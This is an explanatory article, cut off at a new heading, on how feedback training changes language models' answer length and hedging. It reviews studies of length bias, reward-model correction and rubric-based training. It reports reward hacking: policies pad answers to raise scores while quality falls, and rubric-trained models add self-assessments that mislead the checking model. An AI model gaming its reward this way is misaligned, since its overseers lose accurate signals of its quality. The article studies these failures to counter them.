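# How reinforcement learning from feedback affects length, hedging and self-correction in language models

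## What are feedback training, rambling, hedging and self-correction?

In feedback training, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates those people, or from an automatic check, such as running code to test it. Developers use feedback training to make models more helpful and more often correct, but it also changes how the models write. Answers can grow longer without getting better (rambling), or express doubt too often or too rarely (hedging). The training can also affect whether a model takes back its mistakes (self-correction).

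### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. It generates text by sampling a token, appending it to the sequence and repeating. In pretraining, developers use trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code to adjust the model so that it gives a high probability to the token that came next.

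The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, federal money for faith-based groups and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

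The first of those later stages is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^\star$ the example answer, $y^\star_t$ its $t$-th token and $y^\star_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. Every token in the answer has equal weight, so the model learns the length and tone of the examples as well as their content.

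Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes its own answers and is trained on feedback about them, so training can also make bad answers less likely. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that made the sequence standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts for collecting comparisons and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

### Preference training

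Some qualities are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. In one, the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing". The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home. Most adults can immediately pick the better one, and preference training builds on judgements of this kind.

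In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgements first train a reward model. This is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The link between numbers and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $p$, and the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With the strengths written as $p = e^{r}$, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) becomes

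$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\phi$ its parameters. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the winner scores one point above the loser, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The loss also doesn't account for the reason behind a choice. The label is the same whether the rater preferred an answer because it was accurate or because it looked thorough. The label is also the same for a narrow preference and a strong one, a limitation that Wang,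 Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

The policy then trains against the reward model. The objective is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

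$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's answers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much more probable the policy's answers are under the policy than under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. An answer that has become ten times as probable loses $\beta \times \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points.

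The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. A policy that moves far enough from the starting model will produce text that scores high but that no rater would like. Wang and colleagues note that the penalty grows without limit for text to which the starting model gives no probability, so it works well against gibberish. It is less effective against changes in style, because the starting model already gives polite caveats and bulleted lists a fairly high probability, and producing more of them adds little to the penalty.

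This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with the same score keep whatever ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. Where scores differ, the effect is exponential: with $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of half a point multiplies the ratio by $e^5$, about 150. Real training runs stop well short of this ideal, but it shows the direction of the pull. Manners that the reward model does not distinguish survive from the imitation stage, and a manner that it scores even slightly higher can take over.

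Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution and drops the separate reward model. Solving the equation above for $r$ expresses the score through the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. The two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

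$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, the second does the same for the rejected one, and the loss falls as the gap between them widens. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, whereas RLHF scores new answers that the policy generates as it trains. Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Lambert describes runs in which this happens. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to kinds of text that appear in neither answer.

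### Verifiable rewards and reasoning-trained models

For some tasks a short program can replace the rater. Lambert's textbook uses the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's function on known cases and typically gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Rewards checked this way are called verifiable rewards. The Tülu 3 paper named the method in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model in 2025.

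A verifiable reward doesn't depend on a learned estimate of what people like, so a policy has less room to raise its score with text that is merely pleasing. For that reason, and because training runs had become longer, many developers dropped the drift penalty when they moved to this method. Without the penalty, the policy's style can change a lot during training. The check also covers very little of the text. In the prime-number example, it tests one number and none of the working. Developers who care about form have to reward it separately, and several add small rewards for putting the reasoning between the right markers or for keeping to one language.

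Developers produce most reasoning-trained models by making heavy use of verifiable rewards. These models write a long chain of thought, which is the working that comes before the answer to the user. Other models learn to do this by imitating the output of a model trained this way. Lambert gives two DeepSeek models the same request for a short poem about a goldfish. V3, which is not a reasoning model, writes the poem. R1 first writes several paragraphs of planning, which cover possible images, a rhyme scheme and the need to be concise. The difference in length is far greater on hard problems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a length of about 500 tokens for a typical answer from the early RLHF period, and an average of about 23,000 for R1 on a 2025 mathematics competition.

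Developers usually train a model on both kinds of feedback. R1's last training stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences, so a habit in its visible answers could come from either.

### Why the score leaves style open

A preference score or a check applies to the whole answer, and nothing in it shows which words made the difference. Researchers call the task of finding out credit assignment. Wang and colleagues write the common training methods in one form, in which each token's probability moves in proportion to a weight, and the methods differ mainly in that weight. Leaving aside corrections for the policy's movement since it wrote the answers, the weights are:

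| Method | Text it trains on | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, imitation | Existing text | 1, for every token |
| REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement algorithm | The model's own answers | The answer's score, the same for every token |
| GRPO, the algorithm behind R1 | Several of the model's answers to one question | The answer's score relative to the group, the same for every token |
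| DPO | Pairs of answers | Positive throughout the preferred answer, negative throughout the rejected one |
| PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm | The model's own answers | An estimate that varies from token to token |

In most rows of the table, training raises or lowers the probability of an entire answer at once. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that REINFORCE gives every token the same signal regardless of what it contributed, which makes the updates noisy. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a model is trained on reasoning this way, steps that didn't help reach a correct solution can become more likely, and sound steps that came before a mistake can become less likely.

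Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question and four are correct. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage (its score minus the average) of +0.5, and each wrong one −0.5. Suppose also that four of the eight answers open by restating the question. If two of those four are correct, their advantages cancel and training has no net effect on restating. If three are correct, the advantages sum to 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = +1, and restating the question becomes more common, even if it didn't help solve the problem. The more careful attempts may just have happened to begin that way. Over many questions such coincidences tend to average out, but a feature that is consistently more common in correct answers continues to be reinforced.

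PPO reduces the problem but does not remove it. It trains a second network to estimate, at each token, how well the answer will turn out. Zhang objects that this estimate shows what predicts success rather than what causes it. A causal test would return the model to its exact state before a given step, substitute another step, let the model continue under the same conditions, and compare the average rewards. This test takes a great deal of computation, and ordinary training does not include it.

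Preference training can also reinforce a style directly, because raters see the style and may reward it for its own sake. Researchers call it length bias when a rater or reward model favours a certain length for reasons other than quality. A check on the final answer cannot reward style directly, so a writing habit becomes more common because it helps the model reach the answer, because it occurs alongside something that does, or because of a quirk in the algorithm.

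### Three styles and how to measure them

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The plain answer is "Canberra." Here it is in three other styles:

| Style | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rambling | "Great question! Australia is a large country with many famous cities, including Sydney and Melbourne. Its capital is Canberra. So, to sum up, the capital of Australia is Canberra." |
| Hedging | "It is probably Canberra, but I could be mistaken, so please check an official source." |
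| Self-correcting | "It is Sydney. No, Sydney is the largest city; the capital is Canberra." |

A program that checks whether the final answer is "Canberra" would give all of them the same reward. Raters might well rank them, and the rankings would differ from rater to rater.

Rambling is added text that makes the output neither more correct nor more useful. A long answer isn't necessarily rambling, since a proof needs more words than a place name. Researchers therefore usually measure rambling by giving the same questions to two models, or to one model before and after training, and comparing token counts where the answers are equally good. For a long chain of thought, "good" can simply mean correct, and reasoning that continues after it stops improving the answer is called overthinking. Quality is harder to judge for visible answers. Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* shows two replies to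 a question about RLHF, one from a Tülu 3 model after imitation and one from the same family after DPO. The first is four paragraphs of prose, while the second has numbered lists, bold headings and a closing paragraph. Lambert judges the information in them to be similar. Whether the extra structure is rambling depends on whether it helps a reader, so measuring rambling requires a reliable measure of quality.

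A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim or states doubt about it. Whether it belongs there depends on how often the model is right when it speaks that way. Calibration is the agreement between the two: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

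where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ the total, $\text{acc}_b$ the share that is correct and $\text{conf}_b$ the average stated confidence. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence on 60 answers and gets 45 right, then claims 60% on another 40 and gets 24 right. The first group is off by 15 percentage points, the second by none, and the error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. Words such as "probably" need a translation into numbers first, and readers do not agree on one.

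A model can have a low calibration error without being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The model in this example got 69 of 100 answers right, so it could bring its error to zero by claiming 69% confidence every time, but that would not help anyone decide which answers to check. A second useful measure is how often the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

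Self-correction means withdrawing an earlier statement in the same output or conversation and replacing it. It is effective when it replaces a wrong statement with a right one. The standard measure is the share of revisions that repair an error, but it should be reported with the net gain in right answers and the share of all errors repaired. If a model revises 50 answers, turning 20 from wrong to right, 5 from right to wrong and 25 from one wrong answer to another, then 40% of its revisions repair an error and the net gain is 15 answers. If it originally made 200 errors, it repaired only a tenth of them. The trigger for a revision also matters, because a model that changes its answer after a user asks "Are you sure?" may be yielding to the user rather than noticing an error. Counting words like "wait" or "no" measures none of this, since a model can write them and then repeat what it said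 before.

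## Why does training on human preferences lengthen answers?

Raters choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one. A reward model trained on their choices tends to exaggerate this preference, because length is much easier to detect than accuracy or usefulness. When a policy is trained against that reward model, writing more is one of the easiest ways to raise its score. A small bias in the comparisons can therefore double the length of the answers. Recent reward models have much less of this bias than those of 2023, and some now penalize long answers too heavily.

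### From rater to reward model

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the bias towards longer answers at each stage of RLHF. They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack), and conversations in which a language model wrote the worse answer on purpose (RLCD). Always picking the longer answer matches the label in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs, compared with 50% for picking at random.

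They then trained a reward model on each set and measured how closely its scores followed length among eight answers to the same question. The correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. WebGPT's labels favored longer answers the least, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation with length, so the labels alone cannot explain the result.

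To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where the rater had chosen the shorter one. The WebGPT reward model agreed with only 61.5% of held-out judgements. It had learned little about quality, so a small group of easy, length-biased examples could dominate its scores.

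Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found the same shortcut in newer models. They trained reward models on dialogues collected by the AI company Anthropic, then split the test pairs by which answer was longer. A standard reward model built on Google's Gemma2-9B agreed with the rater in 81% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but in only 48% where it was shorter, slightly below chance. Overall accuracy was still 66% because the preferred answer was longer in 58% of the pairs.

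### From reward model to policy

A small bonus for length can outweigh quality once a policy optimises for it. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 0.1 points for every 100 tokens. If two answers are equally good and one is 200 tokens longer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a 55% chance of being preferred, which is about the rate at which the WebGPT labels favour longer answers.

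Now suppose the policy can answer a question in two ways. The concise answer has 100 tokens and a quality of 1.0, and the padded answer has 300 tokens and a quality of 0.9. The concise answer is better, but it scores 1.1 and the padded one scores 1.2. Before reinforcement learning, the model pads 20% of the time. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty:

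| Drift penalty β | Padded answers | Average length | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 140 tokens | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 181 tokens | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 230 tokens | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 295 tokens | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The score rises in every row while quality falls, so a developer who watched only the score would think training was going well. Without the bonus, the same optimisation at β = 0.02 would reduce padding to 0.2%.

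Singhal and colleagues found that PPO against learned reward models raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the higher score came from length, they sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin, where a gain would come mostly from something other than length. These within-bin gains made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

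The best-known experiment in the paper dropped the learned reward model and rewarded length alone. The reward was highest at a target length $L$ and fell on either side of it:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues used language models as simulated raters to compare the resulting answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. As a further control, they sampled eight answers from that earlier model and kept the longest. Each cell gives the share of comparisons won and the average length:

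| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58%, 230 tokens | 58%, 257 tokens | 63%, 94 tokens |
| PPO with the length reward | 56%, 118 tokens | 59%, 252 tokens | 64%, 98 tokens |
| Longest of eight answers | 48%, 141 tokens | 57%, 249 tokens | 52%, 117 tokens |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on thousands of comparisons. However, the simulated raters did not always prefer longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than length-only training but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty explains this result. Repetition would have taken the policy far from its starting model, so it may have had to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, answers on these two datasets grew to more than 160 tokens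 and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

### Length growth under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it also lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, on Anthropic's dialogues and on human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. After training, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. Lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers, as in the example above.

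Park and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting $\alpha$ points per token from the reward in the objective that DPO solves. This adds one term, $\alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|$, inside the brackets of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so length already accounts for part of each preference. At the start of training, every pair would normally have a weight of 0.5 in the update. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair has a weight of 0.38 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which the rater chose the shorter answer.

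The corrected models wrote much shorter answers, and their win rates, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, did not change significantly. When Park and colleagues compared corrected and ordinary runs with the same average length, the corrected runs had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries.

Some of the growth may come from the DPO loss itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is sensitive to length regardless of what raters like. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the sum rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 3 for a 300-token answer, so length changes how strongly an answer affects the loss. The paper reports that a modified loss that reduces this effect made answers 10–40% shorter and improved benchmark results.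 Both causes would have affected the runs of Park and colleagues, and their experiment does not separate them.

### Length bias in model judges

Developers often use a strong language model to compare the answers of weaker ones. These judges are also biased toward longer answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 compared several 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. The win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. A developer who picks the training run with the highest win rate may therefore select for length a second time.

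AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate how often the judge would have chosen each system if the answers had been equally long. This made it harder to climb the leaderboard by writing more. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues point out that the adjustment is limited because it is learned across all the instructions together. Length may matter differently for a recipe and a proof, and an average correction can miss this.

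### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Length can also grow without any rater who likes long answers. For open-ended questions, some developers now write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model check which ones the answer meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the checking model judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rubrics for about 12,500 medical prompts. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

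The rubrics encouraged longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A new sentence can satisfy another inclusion criterion and will rarely undo one that the answer already meets, so adding text usually doesn't lower the score. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

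Three of the strongest models of early 2026 then compared the answers from before and after training. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The instructions for the comparison without the rubric told the judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, so length may have affected the overall rating directly. The drop in factual correctness is more informative than the drop in overall quality. Longer answers contained more claims, and the number of wrong claims also rose.

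Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between inclusion criteria and length a correlation because they did not test it by training on a rebalanced rubric. They also used GRPO, and the way it calculates updates can itself affect length. But the reward clearly mattered too. When they changed only the checking model, to the less accurate GPT-4o-mini, medical answers grew 4.1-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

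### Reward models compared with verifiers

Studies that set RLHF against verifiable rewards usually change both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run and left out the drift penalty. The prompts were competition maths, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model. They measured answer lengths on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended answers:

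| Training prompts | Reward | Median tokens, AlpacaEval | Median tokens, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 668 | 613 |
| Maths or many subjects | Verifier | 434–440 | 734–740 |
| Maths | Reward model | 400 | 698 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 528 | Not reported |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 665 | 892 |
| Chat | Reward model | 729 | 970 |

On AlpacaEval, only the run that combined a reward model with chat prompts produced longer answers than the base model, and only by 9%. With maths prompts, training with the reward model led to shorter answers than training with the verifier. Answer length therefore depended on both the prompts and the reward. This may be because an open question leaves much more room than a maths problem for extra material that a reward model would score highly.

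The Arena-Hard results are less clear, since the median answer length rose in every run, including those with a verifier. The base model is hard to compare against because a quarter of its answers ran until they hit the 4,096-token limit, which raised its mean to 1,444 tokens. After reinforcement learning, at most 3.2% of answers hit the limit, and the mean fell to between 759 and 1,062 tokens in every run for which Yin and colleagues report it. Among the trained models, however, training on more chat prompts with a reward model gave longer answers on both tests.

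Those longer answers were not just padded. After a correction for length and formatting, the chat-trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell only from 79.4% to 77.0%, while the maths model trained with a verifier had 62.8%. The correction made more difference on AlpacaEval, where the chat run and the half-chat run had almost the same uncorrected win rates, 68.8% and 68.1%. Controlling for length lowered the chat run to 61.2% and the half-chat run to 54.0%, even though the half-chat model's median answer was shorter. A difference of a few points in a length-controlled score is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

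### Do recent reward models still favour length?

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of public rankings. The fifth, released in 2023, uses an older type of language model called DeBERTa. For each grade-school maths problem, they prepared a wrong solution, a correct one of about the same length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored each correct version above the wrong solution. A model unbiased by length would do so equally often for both versions.

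| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Wordy correct solution wins | Wordy solution wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of equal length, and it appeared to judge wordy solutions well only because it preferred long text. The four newer models were biased against long answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. It's reasonable to mark down a correct 477-word solution to a simple sum, but not to rank it below a wrong answer, as the AllenAI model did in 44% of cases.

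On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, however, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Part of that may be legitimate, because the figures pool different questions and some questions need longer answers. Comparing 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction avoids this problem, and there the four newer models had average correlations between −0.06 and +0.13. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 in a similar comparison within questions. The answers and questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large.

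These results may also explain the answer lengths that Yin and colleagues measured, because their main reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, this model gave lower scores to wordy maths solutions and slightly higher scores to longer answers to AlpacaEval instructions. Policies trained against it wrote short answers after maths prompts and longer ones after chat prompts.

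### How developers correct a reward model

The simplest correction is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the new reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. They also tried changes to the reinforcement learning stage, including a length penalty, but answers still got longer.

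Counterfactual pairs isolate length more precisely. These are two versions of one answer that differ in length and agree in everything that should matter, like the short and wordy maths solutions above. Fein and colleagues used such pairs to find the part of the reward model's internal state that tracks length. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. Subtracting the average list for short versions from the average for wordy ones gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length one. The correction removes whatever lies along that direction:

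$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The reward model then computes its score from $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$, without retraining. The last column of the table above gives the results. The correction removed DeBERTa's preference for wordy solutions and most of the penalty in three of the newer models, but made little difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

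A third method fits a curve to the length bias. Zhao and colleagues found that scores in their reward model rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in places declined. Many earlier corrections assume instead that every extra token adds the same amount to the score. If the bonus is actually 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a 300-token answer gets an unearned bonus of 1 point, but a flat penalty of 0.01 per token would subtract 3.

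To fit the curve, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. They then continued training the reward model on human comparisons, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and those predictions. Training switched between the two models every eight steps, so the curve was updated as the bias changed. With a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where the rater had preferred the shorter answer and fell from 81% to 74% on the others. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the corrected reward model labelled the pairs for DPO, the resulting policy's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its win rate against the model before DPO rose from 61.7% to 67.3%.

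Developers can also calibrate a reward model's scores after training, without access to its internals. Huang and colleagues published a method in 2025 that estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and subtracts it. Fein and colleagues tested this method on AlpacaEval. With all the answers pooled, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same instruction, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, often with the opposite sign after calibration. Fein and colleagues' own correction reduced it to 0.04.

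The difference matters because a policy selects only among answers to the same question. Suppose the data contain short answers to "When did the war end?" and long ones to "Why did the war begin?". When the data are pooled, anything that raises scores for the second question will look like an effect of length. Subtracting that effect could penalise the better answers to either question.

### When a long answer is the right one

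All these corrections face the objection that length can be a sign of quality. Zhao and colleagues raise it against their own method. People often prefer detailed answers, and some prompts ask for them, so length and preference may truly be correlated. If so, training that pushes the correlation to zero removes some real information. The newer models' poor results on wordy maths solutions show that a correction can go too far.

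Adaptive methods try to vary the allowance for length with the question. They build on ODIN, a reward model that Chen and colleagues published in 2024. ODIN has two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and training keeps them as separate as possible. In 2025 Bu and colleagues added a component that adjusts the weighting of the reward to suit the prompt, so a request for a date and a request for a travel guide can have different allowances for length. Measuring bias among answers to the same question, as Fein and colleagues do, also helps, because a question isn't penalized for having long answers.

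No method yet determines how long an answer should be. Researchers can pad a maths solution and know that it is still correct, but an extra paragraph in a medical answer changes what the reader learns, so someone has to judge whether it is worth reading. A method that adapts length to the question needs examples of these judgments, which come from raters or model judges that may themselves be biased towards longer answers.

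### Other signs of over-optimisation

Length bias is one case of over-optimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising after its real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this in the medical run with the weaker checking model. The training reward rose to the end, but the score on HealthBench, a separate test that grades medical answers against physicians' criteria, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The team also measured the weighted share of newly credited criteria for which all three stronger models rejected the credit. This share rose from 39% to 65% over the run, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger checking model.

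The wrongly credited answers had met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or mentioned a related topic instead of the required one. Crediting such answers favours vague text that touches on many subjects. A developer could stop such a run early, but would see no reason to in the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric while it writes, then measure how much less probable the same answers are without it. In all their runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked.

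Over-optimisation also affects wording. Lambert's textbook lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model", along with repetition and too many apologies. Such a phrase spreads if it adds a little to the score in many contexts. In the medical rubrics, 11.3% of the weight was for style and communication and 8.4% was for safety disclaimers, so a standard sentence about seeing a doctor could earn credit on many unrelated questions. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained on rubrics added long assessments of their own answers, which misled the checking model.

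Some reward models favour the style of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of that model relative to the other nine, and compared this with the answer's reward. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Training against these reward models could make a policy write more like that model, although Fein and colleagues did not train any policies to check. This bias is harder to remove than length bias because it doesn't lie along a single direction in the reward model's internal state.

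## Does feedback training make models hedge too much or too little?

Feedback training can make models hedge both too much and too little. It can add routine caveats regardless of whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and it tends to remove expressions of doubt that would help readers decide which answers to check. Raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and most automatic checks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Rewards that score a model's stated confidence correct much of this problem, but they help less on unfamiliar kinds of question. Reasoning-trained models often estimate their confidence better when asked, but they are worse at declining questions that have no answer.

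### Routine caveats and informative doubt

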